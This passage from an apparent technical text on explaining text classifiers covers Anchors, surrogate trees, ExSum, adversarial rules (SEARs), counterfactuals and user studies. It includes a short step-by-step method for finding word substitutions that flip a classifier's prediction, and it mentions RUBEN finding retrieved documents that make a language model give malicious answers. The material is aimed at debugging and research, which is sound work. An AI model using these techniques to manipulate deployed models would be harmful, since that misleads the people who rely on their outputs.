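cov(A) = E over z from D of [A(z)]

Precision is the share of copies satisfying the rule for which the classifier repeats its original prediction. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so a rule can be perfectly precise about a mistake. Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. Since the method can only estimate precision from a sample, it looks for

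the A with the highest cov(A) such that P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95 and δ, the accepted risk of error, to 0.05.

For the film classifier, suppose every copy of "Spielberg film, not great" keeps each word outside the rule with probability one half. The classifier labels a copy negative only if it contains "not" and "great" and lacks "Spielberg".

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
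|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| film | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| not | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| great | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Spielberg | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Only "Spielberg" passes the threshold, so the anchor is the director's name. This identifies the fault without the ambiguity about "great" that LIME and Shapley values leave.

The film review has only 15 possible rules, but the method can't test every rule for a longer review. It starts with the empty rule and creates candidates by adding one word at a time. To choose which candidates to test further, it uses an algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each run of the classifier on a copy is a play, which wins if the prediction stays the same.

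The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. At each step, it draws one more copy for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance of 0.1. For the film review, it would soon stop sampling for "not" and "great" and use most queries on "Spielberg" and "film".

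The leader must then pass the threshold with statistical confidence. The method draws more copies as long as 0.95 lies between the two bounds on the leader's precision. The classifier labels every copy containing "Spielberg" positive. If the rule's true precision were only 0.95, 59 positive copies in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so a single test would need 59 copies. The search needs more because it makes many comparisons.

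If no candidate passes, the method adds another word. It keeps the ten best candidates in each round, so one bad choice doesn't ruin the result. Once it has found an anchor, it drops all candidates with lower coverage, since adding words can't increase coverage. The search always ends, because a rule containing the whole text is an anchor. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes speeding up the search by reusing and adapting earlier rules.

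### A review that breaks the rule

Adding "dull" to the film review gives "Dull Spielberg film, not great", with a score of 0.2 + 2.0 − 2.5 + 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.8. The prediction is negative even though the review contains "Spielberg" and the rule had a precision of 1.0. The search could not find this exception because it only removes words from the original review, which did not contain "dull". The precision of 1.0 applies only to the perturbation distribution and does not guarantee that the rule holds for new reviews.

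Ribeiro and colleagues describe a different distribution for text, in which words are replaced with others of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely. "Great" could then become "dull", and "Spielberg film, not dull" has a score of −0.8. Suppose the method replaces each free word half the time. If it chose "dull" for more than a tenth of the replacements of "great", the precision of "Spielberg" would fall below 0.95 and the anchor would grow to "Spielberg" and "great". The longer rule would still apply to "Dull Spielberg film, not great".

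But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the official code doesn't offer this kind of replacement. By default, it replaces each free word with an unknown-word token with probability one half. For a classifier that only checks for particular words, this has the same effect as deleting the word. Users can have BERT fill in the gaps instead.

Lopardo and colleagues also mention that Delaunay and colleagues proposed letting rules refer to absent words. For the film classifier, the Spielberg rule could then exclude reviews that contain "dull". But finding out that "dull" matters requires searching for changes that flip the prediction, as adversarial methods do.

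Two anchors can also contradict each other. For the review "Not great", which the classifier calls negative, deleting either word makes the prediction positive, so the anchor consists of both. "Spielberg film, not great" satisfies both this rule and the Spielberg rule, which predict opposite classes. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest alerting the user when they occur.

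### Tests against LIME

The paper's measurements of precision and coverage against LIME come from tables of data about people and loans, not from text. Ribeiro and colleagues explained predictions on one part of the data and simulated users who applied the explanations to another. For anchors, it is clear when a rule applies. For LIME, they simulated one user who applied every explanation to every case, and another who made a prediction only when LIME's linear model gave a high enough probability. They tuned that threshold on the test data so that the second user was as precise as the anchors, which no real user could do. These are the results for one of three types of model, a combination of 400 decision trees:

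| Data | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME (every case) | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Reoffending | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

Anchors were always more precise than LIME applied to every case, across all three types of model. With the tuned threshold, LIME had higher coverage in five of nine comparisons and anchors in four. A single anchor covers few cases, but ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the reoffending data.

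The 26 participants in the user study were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They tried to predict a model's output on new cases, and could answer "I don't know". For the income and reoffending data, they answered ten questions after seeing ten predictions without explanations, ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Each student got LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. They did the same for questions about two images, with 20 questions before the explanation and 20 after.

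| After one explanation | Correct when answering, LIME | Correct when answering, anchors | Questions answered, LIME | Questions answered, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Reoffending | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First image | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second image | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Students with anchors were rarely wrong, mainly because they knew when not to answer. They also needed less time, for instance 13 seconds per prediction on the income data, versus 28.5 with LIME. But multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct suggests that students with LIME gave more correct answers on all four tasks. On the income data, they were right on about 61 per cent of all questions and wrong on 28 per cent, while students with anchors were right on 43 per cent and never wrong.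 Anchors are the better choice if a wrong expectation does more harm than having none.

After the second explanation, precision on the income data was 87.4 per cent with anchors and 89.9 per cent with LIME, so anchors no longer had an advantage there. On the reoffending data, precision was 95.8 per cent with anchors and 72.9 per cent with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

### Rules that are too narrow or arbitrary

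Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the boundary between classes, because almost any change flips it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model placed in the higher income group with a probability of 0.57. His anchor has nine conditions, including his race, age group, education and type of job. It applies to hardly anyone else and shows little except that the prediction was close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's scores may be more useful in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the search may fail to find a suitable rule if the required precision is too strict.

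Anchors can miss a classifier's most heavily weighted words when a prediction is far from the decision boundary. Lopardo and colleagues studied a simplified version of Anchors that checks every possible rule, and proved that for linear classifiers it selects the words with the largest positive weights, adjusted for how rare each word is. They then ran the official code on logistic regressions trained on three collections of reviews, and compared each anchor with the top-weighted words. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. The average overlap was only 0.32 for film reviews from IMDb, but rose to 0.59 for those that the classifier called positive with a probability below 0.75.

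Their explanation is that a confident prediction stays the same when most words are removed, so many short rules pass the threshold and the code picks one more or less at random. The words in such an anchor are sufficient for the prediction, but other words would have been too. For neural networks, they found that anchors overlapped in a similar way with the words that had the largest gradients, again adjusted for rarity. An anchor can therefore contain much the same information as a list of word scores, presented as a rule.

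Repeating a word can also remove it from the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues used a model that classifies a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor for "Food is very good!" is these two words, but if "very" occurs five times, it usually disappears from the anchor. The code deletes each occurrence independently with probability 1/2, so at least one of the five survives with probability 1 − 1/32 = 0.97, which is above the threshold. With four occurrences, the probability is 0.94, which is below it. LIME doesn't have this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

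If "Spielberg" occurs three times in an otherwise unchanged review, the rule "film" has a precision of 1 − 1/32 = 0.97 for the film classifier and counts as an anchor, although the classifier gives "film" no weight. Choosing the most precise of the short rules would still produce "Spielberg", but the official code does not include this step.

The paper defines coverage as the share of altered copies to which a rule applies, which is half for the Spielberg rule. Lopardo and colleagues instead use the share of documents in a collection that contain the rule's words. If 40 of 1,000 reviews mention Spielberg, this coverage is 4 per cent, which is more useful to someone who wants to know how often the rule will apply.

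### Global rules from surrogate trees

A developer can also look for one set of rules for the whole model. A common method is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the predictions of a complex one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces the approach to TREPAN, a 1995 method by Craven and Shavlik that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. The developer runs the network on many inputs and trains the tree on its outputs instead of the correct labels. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf (end point) is then an if-then rule.

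Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original model. A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss the faults that a debugger is looking for. Suppose a surrogate tree for the film classifier has two rules for negative predictions, one for reviews with "dull" and one for reviews with both "not" and "great", and calls everything else positive. If only 40 of 1,000 reviews mention Spielberg, and two of them say "not great" and none "dull", the tree agrees with the classifier on 99.8 per cent of the reviews. It disagrees only on those two, which it correctly labels negative, while the classifier labels them positive because they mention Spielberg. The tree's rules leave out this shortcut.

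*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that global surrogates can hide such differences, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogates are unreliable. One way is to report fidelity for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does. If 50 of the reviews contain "not" and "great", the fidelity at that leaf is 96 per cent, which is a clearer sign than the whole-tree figure that something is missing.

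Exact agreement is possible for some models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be turned into a single tree with identical predictions. They also proved that checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Neural networks that process text are usually only approximated. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) used a random forest to imitate a language model that grades essays. The forest left between 5 and 19 per cent of the variation in grades unexplained, so its account of which features matter covers only the rest.

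Fidelity also doesn't show why the original model is better than a simple one. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a neural network's numerical predictions but lacked its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, a linear model trained directly on the data did better than the surrogate.

### Testing the rules that readers infer

People who read word scores also form rules of their own, usually without checking them. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) starts with a film review that praises a script as "memorable for some great one-liners". For a RoBERTa classifier, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words get high scores and that the classifier ignores stop words (common words such as "for", "the" and "of").

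ExSum (short for explanation summary) turns such conclusions into testable rules. Each rule defines a group of words and a range in which their scores should fall. Zhou and colleagues then measure three quantities:

- coverage, the share of all words to which the rule applies;
- validity, the share of those words whose scores fall in the range;
- sharpness, which is one minus the probability that the score of a random word falls in the range.

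Sharpness is necessary because a range from −1 to 1 would always be valid. The rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48 had a sharpness of 99.8 per cent but was right only 3.1 per cent of the time. To make it right 90 per cent of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, from which the reader learns little more than that the score is rarely negative. The rule that stop words score between −0.05 and 0.05 was right 64 per cent of the time, so more than a third of them had a noticeable effect.

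Stop words also tended to have positive scores. Masking them in SHAP makes sentences ungrammatical, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the positive scores to the classifier's bias against such sentences. This bias may matter little for complete reviews, since few reviewers would make the errors that masking introduces.

Reading more explanations had limited benefit. Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who derived rules about positive words and stop words from up to 30 explanations. With ten explanations, only one combination of rule and method was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Writing a separate rule for each word worked better, but 30 explanations produced over 500 rules, and similar words had very different ranges.

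Writing nine ExSum rules by hand, with the help of a program that tunes the ranges, took about three hours. Together the rules covered every word and were right for 89.4 per cent of the words in 1,910 new sentences. Ranges this wide would contain a random word's score about 74 per cent of the time, so even this careful summary gives only a rough idea of the classifier. ExSum also takes the SHAP scores as given and can't detect whether they are faithful.

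### Rules for language models

*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to language models that are given retrieved documents in the prompt. Its rules refer to whole documents instead of words. One rule is that the model ranks Oxford first whenever the retrieved documents include a university ranking from Times Higher Education. To find such rules, one can run the model with every combination of documents and check which documents always lead to the same output, whatever others are included. This is feasible for five documents, which have 32 combinations, and Rorseth and colleagues skip those that can't yield new rules.

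*RUBEN* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to find documents that make a model produce malicious answers. It looks for minimal rules, so it drops "documents 2 and 5" if document 2 is enough on its own. *RUBEN* notes that the rules may change from one run to the next because language models can answer the same prompt differently.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, used global rules to explain two language models that judge whether a text is harmful. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, and the method explained that it did so because of "cutting off heads" and despite the "culinary context". A second language model suggests such concepts, and a third keeps only those that fit the words LIME scored highest. The method then merges the explanations of many predictions into a short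 list of rules.

They checked the rules on seven datasets and compared them with GELPE, which trains a surrogate decision tree on important words. Their rules agreed with the judge Granite Guardian on 71 to 98 per cent of the texts, while GELPE's trees agreed with it on 22 to 71 per cent. Neither method was consistently better for the other judge, LlamaGuard. One of GELPE's trees agreed with LlamaGuard on 73 per cent of the texts but had an F1 score of only 0.16, which suggests that it mostly predicted the more common class.

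In another test, Gajcin and colleagues added irrelevant text before and after the inputs. On one dataset, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. The researchers count this as robustness. But rules meant to describe the judge should fail where it fails, so the result is better evidence that the rules miss one of its weaknesses.

Eighteen colleagues saw one of the two kinds of explanation and predicted the judge's decision on ten prompts. They were right 60 per cent of the time with the new rules and 58 per cent with GELPE's. The difference was not statistically significant, and Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

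Other rules describe a model's internal parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies features of GPT-2 small, which are patterns in its internal states that become active for certain texts. One feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". The paper derives such rules from the model's weights and tests whether they predict which features are active in held-out texts. The rules predicted this fairly well in the early layers and less well in later ones.

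Some features need a rule about an absent word, like the missing condition about "dull". One responds to the end of web addresses unless "twitter" occurs in the text. Readers who only look at texts that activate the feature will easily miss this, because those texts don't contain the word. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect of such words by inserting them. The more copies they added, the more weakly the features responded.

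*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) first extracts rules that predict when a language model succeeds at a task, then looks for the neurons behind them by switching off parts of the model. It scores the final rules on held-out data.

The simplest approach is to ask the model to state its rule. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), GPT-4 learned from examples how to sort objects, stated the rule it had inferred and classified new objects. The stated rule may differ from the one the model uses, so the study checked whether applying the stated rule would produce the same classifications as GPT-4.

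## Smallest changes that flip a prediction: adversarial rules for text models

Anchors show what keeps a prediction the same, while an adversarial explanation is the smallest change that flips it. The film classifier correctly labels "Scorsese film, not great" negative, with a score of −0.8. Replacing "Scorsese" with "Spielberg" raises the score to 0.7 and makes the prediction positive. Only the name differs between the two reviews, so changing it must have flipped the prediction.

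In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated the search for small changes that flip a prediction and turned the results into general replacement rules. Four of the rules, including one that only replaced "color" with "colour", changed more than 10 per cent of the predictions of a model that answers questions about images.

### The search for a small change

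The problem has the same form for any classifier:

find the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the classifier, x the original input, x′ the altered one and d a measure of the distance between them. For a photograph, a program can follow the gradient and change many pixels very slightly until the prediction flips, often without any visible difference. Text doesn't allow such small steps. No word lies halfway between "Scorsese" and "Spielberg", and a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. The program has to replace whole words, and there are too many possible replacements to try them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a four-word review has about 40,000 variants with one word replaced and about 600 million with two.

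Many methods therefore use word scores to decide where to start, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes. A basic search has four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score moves towards the other class.
2. Take the word with the largest effect and try its permitted substitutes, such as synonyms.
3. If none of them flips the prediction, keep the one that moved the score furthest and go on to the next word.
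4. Stop when the prediction flips or a set number of words has changed.

In "Scorsese film, not great", deleting "not" raises the score by 3.0, deleting "great" raises it by 1.0, and deleting "Scorsese" or "film" has no effect. The search therefore starts with "not". The classifier has no term for "hardly", so if "hardly" is a permitted substitute for "not", the search ends with that replacement.

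| Replacement | z | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | negative | negative |
| "not" → "hardly" | 2.2 | positive | negative |
| "great" → "good" | 0.2 | positive | negative |
| "Scorsese" → "Spielberg" | 0.7 | positive | negative |
| "not" → "truly" | 2.2 | positive | positive |

The search has found a real fault, since the classifier recognises only one form of negation. But it would not have found the Spielberg shortcut. "Scorsese" has a deletion score of zero, so the search would try it last, and deletion can't measure the effect of a word that isn't in the text. To find the shortcut, a tester has to try other directors' names.

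The list of permitted substitutes matters as much as the search. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) notes that methods based on synonyms aim to preserve meaning and grammar without arousing suspicion. "Wherefore" is a synonym for "why", but it would look odd in a modern question. Other methods misspell words so that the model no longer recognises them.

### Paraphrases that flip the prediction

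Ribeiro and colleagues wanted changes that real users might make. One of their models, which answered questions about text passages, correctly answered "What has been the result of this publicity?" with "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". Shortening "What has" to "What's" changed the answer to just "teacher misconduct". HotFlip, an earlier method by Ebrahimi and colleagues, caused the same wrong answer by changing "has" to "haL", a typo few people would make.

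To generate paraphrases, Ribeiro and colleagues translated each sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English. The translation models assign each result x′ a probability P(x′|x). These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. The method therefore divides by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

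S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Crowd workers judged whether sample pairs had the same meaning, and the score threshold that best separated their answers was 0.0008. A paraphrase can therefore be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass. The program runs the model on the paraphrases until the prediction changes or the scores fall below this threshold. A paraphrase that passes and flips the prediction is called a semantically equivalent adversary. For example, the image model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when the question began with "What colour" or "Which color".

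An experiment compared the program with crowd workers, who had ten attempts to flip each of 100 correct predictions per task by rephrasing the text. Other workers judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. The program succeeded in 36 per cent of the comparisons for questions about images and 26 per cent for film reviews, while the crowd workers succeeded in 34 and 25 per cent. Workers who picked the closest paraphrase from the program's top five did best, at 45 and 33 per cent. The program and the people often succeeded on different texts. People restructured whole sentences, while the program made small changes that people overlooked.

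### From paraphrases to rules

Thousands of altered questions are too many to read individually, so Ribeiro and colleagues generalised them into search-and-replace rules called semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" flips a prediction, the simplest rule replaces "What" with "Which". But this rule also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program therefore also proposes narrower rules that include a neighbouring word or its part of speech, such as replacing "What" with "Which" only before a noun. It discards any rule that, according to the similarity score, keeps the meaning in less than 90 per cent of cases.

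From the remaining rules, it selects a set R, no larger than a person is willing to read, that maximises

Σ over x of max over r in R of [ S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)) ]

where r(x) is the text after applying rule r, and SEA is 1 if the result is a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. Each text counts only once, through its best rule, so a second rule that flips the same predictions adds nothing. LIME's submodular pick avoids repetitive explanations in the same way. Finding the best set would take too long, but adding the most useful rule at each step achieves at least 63 per cent of the maximum. Finally, people read the selected rules and reject those that change the meaning.

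Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to three models. They counted only predictions that had been correct, so every flip was a new error.

| Model | Rule | Flipped | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | "?" → "??" | 3% | Length of the Rhine: "1,230 km" became "more than 1,050,000" |
| Questions about images | "What" → "Which" before a noun | 3.9% | Colour of a jet: "gray" became "white" |
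| Questions about images | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% | Colour of a tray: "pink" became "green" |
| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% | "It was a really good show to watch" became negative |
| Film reviews | "movie" → "film" | 2% | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked" became positive |

The image model's training data contained no questions beginning with "Which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the model makes errors on "colour" because its data is mostly American. The last rule suggests the same association between "film" and high ratings that led another classifier to misclassify "Really good movie".

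### Experts' rules and retraining

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 experts to write up to ten rules each. The experts were students, graduates and professors with graduate training in machine learning or NLP. They could test their rules on the data and immediately see how many predictions flipped. Afterwards, they checked 20 SEARs per task and accepted those that kept the meaning, but at most ten of the accepted rules counted.

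| | Questions about images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by accepted SEARs | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent checking SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The experts had to guess where the model was weak, while the program could query it on thousands of paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues counted the flips on the same validation data that both had searched for rules, so the percentages may be lower on new texts. Reusing the data probably favours the program, which searched more thoroughly, but it shouldn't affect the comparison much.

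To repair the models, Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, four for images and 16 for film reviews. They applied these rules to the training data, added the altered copies with their labels unchanged, and retrained. The rules had caused errors on 12.6 per cent of the altered validation texts in both tasks. After retraining, this fell to 1.4 per cent for images and 3.4 per cent for reviews. The error rate on ordinary validation data rose from 44.4 to 45.7 per cent for images and fell from 22.1 to 21.3 per cent for reviews. These changes were no larger than those from retraining with a different random start.

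The same method would work on the film classifier. A developer could copy unfavourable reviews of other directors' films, insert Spielberg's name and keep the negative label. Training would then give the name a smaller weight because it would occur in many unfavourable reviews. However, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the repaired models with the same rules they had used for retraining, so the results don't show whether the models became more robust to other rephrasings of a question.

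### Edits that change the meaning

The experts accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of the 20 for questions about images, although every rule had passed the automatic filter. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in". For a picture with lights switched on, it changed "What is on?" to "What is in?", and the model's answer changed from "lights" to "the television". The two questions mean different things, so the change in answer is not an error. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their similarity score penalised changed prepositions too little and favoured common words. Without the human check, more than half of the rules for images would have been counted as revealing faults that might not exist.

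Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They instead added to the passage a sentence that did not contradict the correct answer. They also distinguished oversensitive models, which change their answer when the meaning stays the same, from overstable models, which keep their answer when the meaning changes. SEARs can only find oversensitivity. The image model that gave the same answer when asked how fast the bricks were speaking was overstable, and a search for flipped predictions would have missed that fault.

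Requiring the same meaning also rules out some useful changes. "Scorsese film" and "Spielberg film" are not paraphrases, so a translation model would be unlikely to turn one into the other, and SEARs would probably miss the Spielberg shortcut. Only the correct label has to stay the same, which is a weaker condition, but checking it requires someone who understands the task.

### Counterfactual explanations

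Replacing "not" with "truly" also flips the film classifier's prediction, but correctly, because the review is now favourable. Such a change can still serve as a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for another outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

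Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that finding a counterfactual and finding an adversarial example are the same optimisation problem, a search for the closest input with a different prediction. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, quotes Wachter and colleagues' description of an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but disagrees with it. He imagines a classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, since some image of a 3 will be close to an image of a 9, but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies anything. He concludes that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual does not.

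By this definition, changing "Scorsese film, not great" to "Spielberg film, not great" creates an adversarial example. The reverse change gives a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier gets the Scorsese review right. A developer can learn from either change that the classifier uses the director's name as a shortcut.

Freiesleben also argues that a counterfactual has to be the closest possible input, while an adversarial example only has to be close. "Spielberg movie, not great" fools the film classifier just as well as "Spielberg film, not great". But it is a misleading explanation, because a reader might conclude that replacing "film" with "movie" also mattered.

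*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, but by their purposes. Attackers often want a change that nobody notices, while a loan applicant needs one that is realistic and within her power. Freiesleben replies that purposes vary from user to user and can't define a concept. In practice, the two kinds of methods can produce similar results. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their solutions can differ.

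### Explanation or proof of a weakness

Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial example explains anything. The survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) counts it as an explanation because it shows which type of edit changed the output, as do Madsen and colleagues. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the classifier on both texts, whereas LIME's scores depend on a kernel and influence estimates depend on approximations. Freiesleben also cites Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial examples arise because models use signals that predict the label well but that people don't use. "Spielberg" is one such signal. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an adversarial example reveals part of what the model has learned.

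Browne and Swift object that the same computation explains nothing if the parts of the input have no meaning for the reader. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make an image classifier wrong, but knowing which pixel doesn't help anyone understand the decision. They count letters, like pixels, as raw data with little meaning. By this standard, changing the director explains the film classifier's mistake, but changing "has" to "haL" doesn't explain the wrong answer.

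An adversarial example is strong evidence about the effect of one change, but only weak evidence about anything else. Changing "color" to "colour" shows that the image model is fragile, but not why it originally answered "pink". Three different one-word changes to "Scorsese film, not great" fool the film classifier. Each reveals a different gap or shortcut, but none fully explains the original prediction.

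A rule that flips hundreds of predictions is more informative than a single flipped prediction, because it describes how the model behaves on a whole group of inputs. Even so, the explanation for the image model's failure on "Which" questions came from the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues present SEARs as a debugging tool that complements explanations of individual predictions. Those explanations can't reveal a problem with "Which" if no question in the data contains the word, but SEARs can generate questions that do.

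### Asking language models for their own counterfactuals

A language model used as a classifier can also suggest the change itself. The tester asks the model for a prediction, then for a small edit that would change it, and runs the model on the edited text to check. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On sentences from film reviews, the edits from six of the seven changed the prediction at least 84 per cent of the time. But these edits were large, with an average edit distance of 42 to 80 per cent of the text's length.

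The models did far worse when they had to change a maths problem so that their own answer would be a given number, succeeding in at most 13 per cent of attempts. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to make the answer 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26. Success rates were much higher when the earlier conversation remained in the prompt, rising from 0 to 86 per cent for one Mistral model. That conversation contains the target number, which a model can simply repeat, so the final prediction has to be made in a fresh conversation.

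Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the edits were the smallest possible. This is almost impossible to check for free text, so they used descriptions of people and houses with only two to four features. They asked each of seven models to classify every combination of values, up to 1,936 per task, which gave them the exact answer to the optimisation problem. They then measured the excess distance, which is how much further an edit goes than the smallest one that works, as a share of the largest distance in the data. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

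| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, asked for any counterfactual | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Excess distance, asked for the smallest | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Exactly the smallest edit, asked for any | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly the smallest edit, asked for the smallest | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When Mayne and colleagues asked for any counterfactual, all of o3's edits flipped its prediction, but many were extreme. To raise a house's predicted price, it often chose the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When they asked for the smallest edit, only around 40 per cent of its edits on the income data flipped the prediction. The excess distances in the second row cover only the edits that did, so they overstate the model's performance. No model found the smallest edit in more than 32 per cent of cases on any task.

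In a separate test, o3 always identified the closest of four alternatives, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning texts from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found that it reasoned about some external classifier without trying to predict its own answers. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report better results for larger models. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and natural language inference. On film reviews, the share of edits that flipped the model's own prediction rose from 3 per cent for the Llama model with one billion parameters to 82 per cent for the one with 70 billion, and from 17 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 94 per cent for the largest. Mayne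 and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of Kalyvas and colleagues' gains came below that size. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original, but did not check whether a smaller edit would also have flipped the prediction. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how often the edits changed passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. Asking the models to list the decisive words before editing improved this score but didn't reliably produce more flips. For Qwen with 32 billion parameters, the share of film-review edits in marked passages rose from 43 to 60 per cent, while flips fell from 92 to 82 per cent. The score measures plausibility. A model that relied on the director's name and correctly changed only that name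 would score low, because nobody would mark "Spielberg" as evidence of a good review. Changing "not great" to "great" would score high and flip the prediction without revealing that the model relied on the name.

Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how their answers would change if the input were different. Both did substantially better than the original model, including on a different task, which was to tell whether a hint planted in the prompt had affected the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding models for mentioning a factor in their explanations only if changing that factor flips their decision.

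## Do explanations help people predict a model? Two user experiments

Someone who understands why a classifier makes its predictions should be able to guess what it will do with a new input. A person who knows that the film classifier adds 1.5 for "Spielberg" can predict that it will label "Spielberg film, not great" positive, while most other people would guess negative. Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output on new inputs.

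*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) tested three kinds of explanation on 13 students, who understood rules best and similar examples worst. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five methods under stricter conditions and found that none clearly helped students predict a text classifier's outputs.

### Rules, keywords and similar emails

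The emails in the first experiment came from an employee of Enron, an American energy company, who had sorted 122 of them into the folders Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. Stumpf and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict the folder and generated three explanations for each email:

- The rule-based explanation was the if-then rule that had decided the folder, for instance one that put emails from a certain sender in Resumé.
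- The keyword-based explanation listed up to five words in the email that counted most in favour of the folder and up to five that counted most against it.
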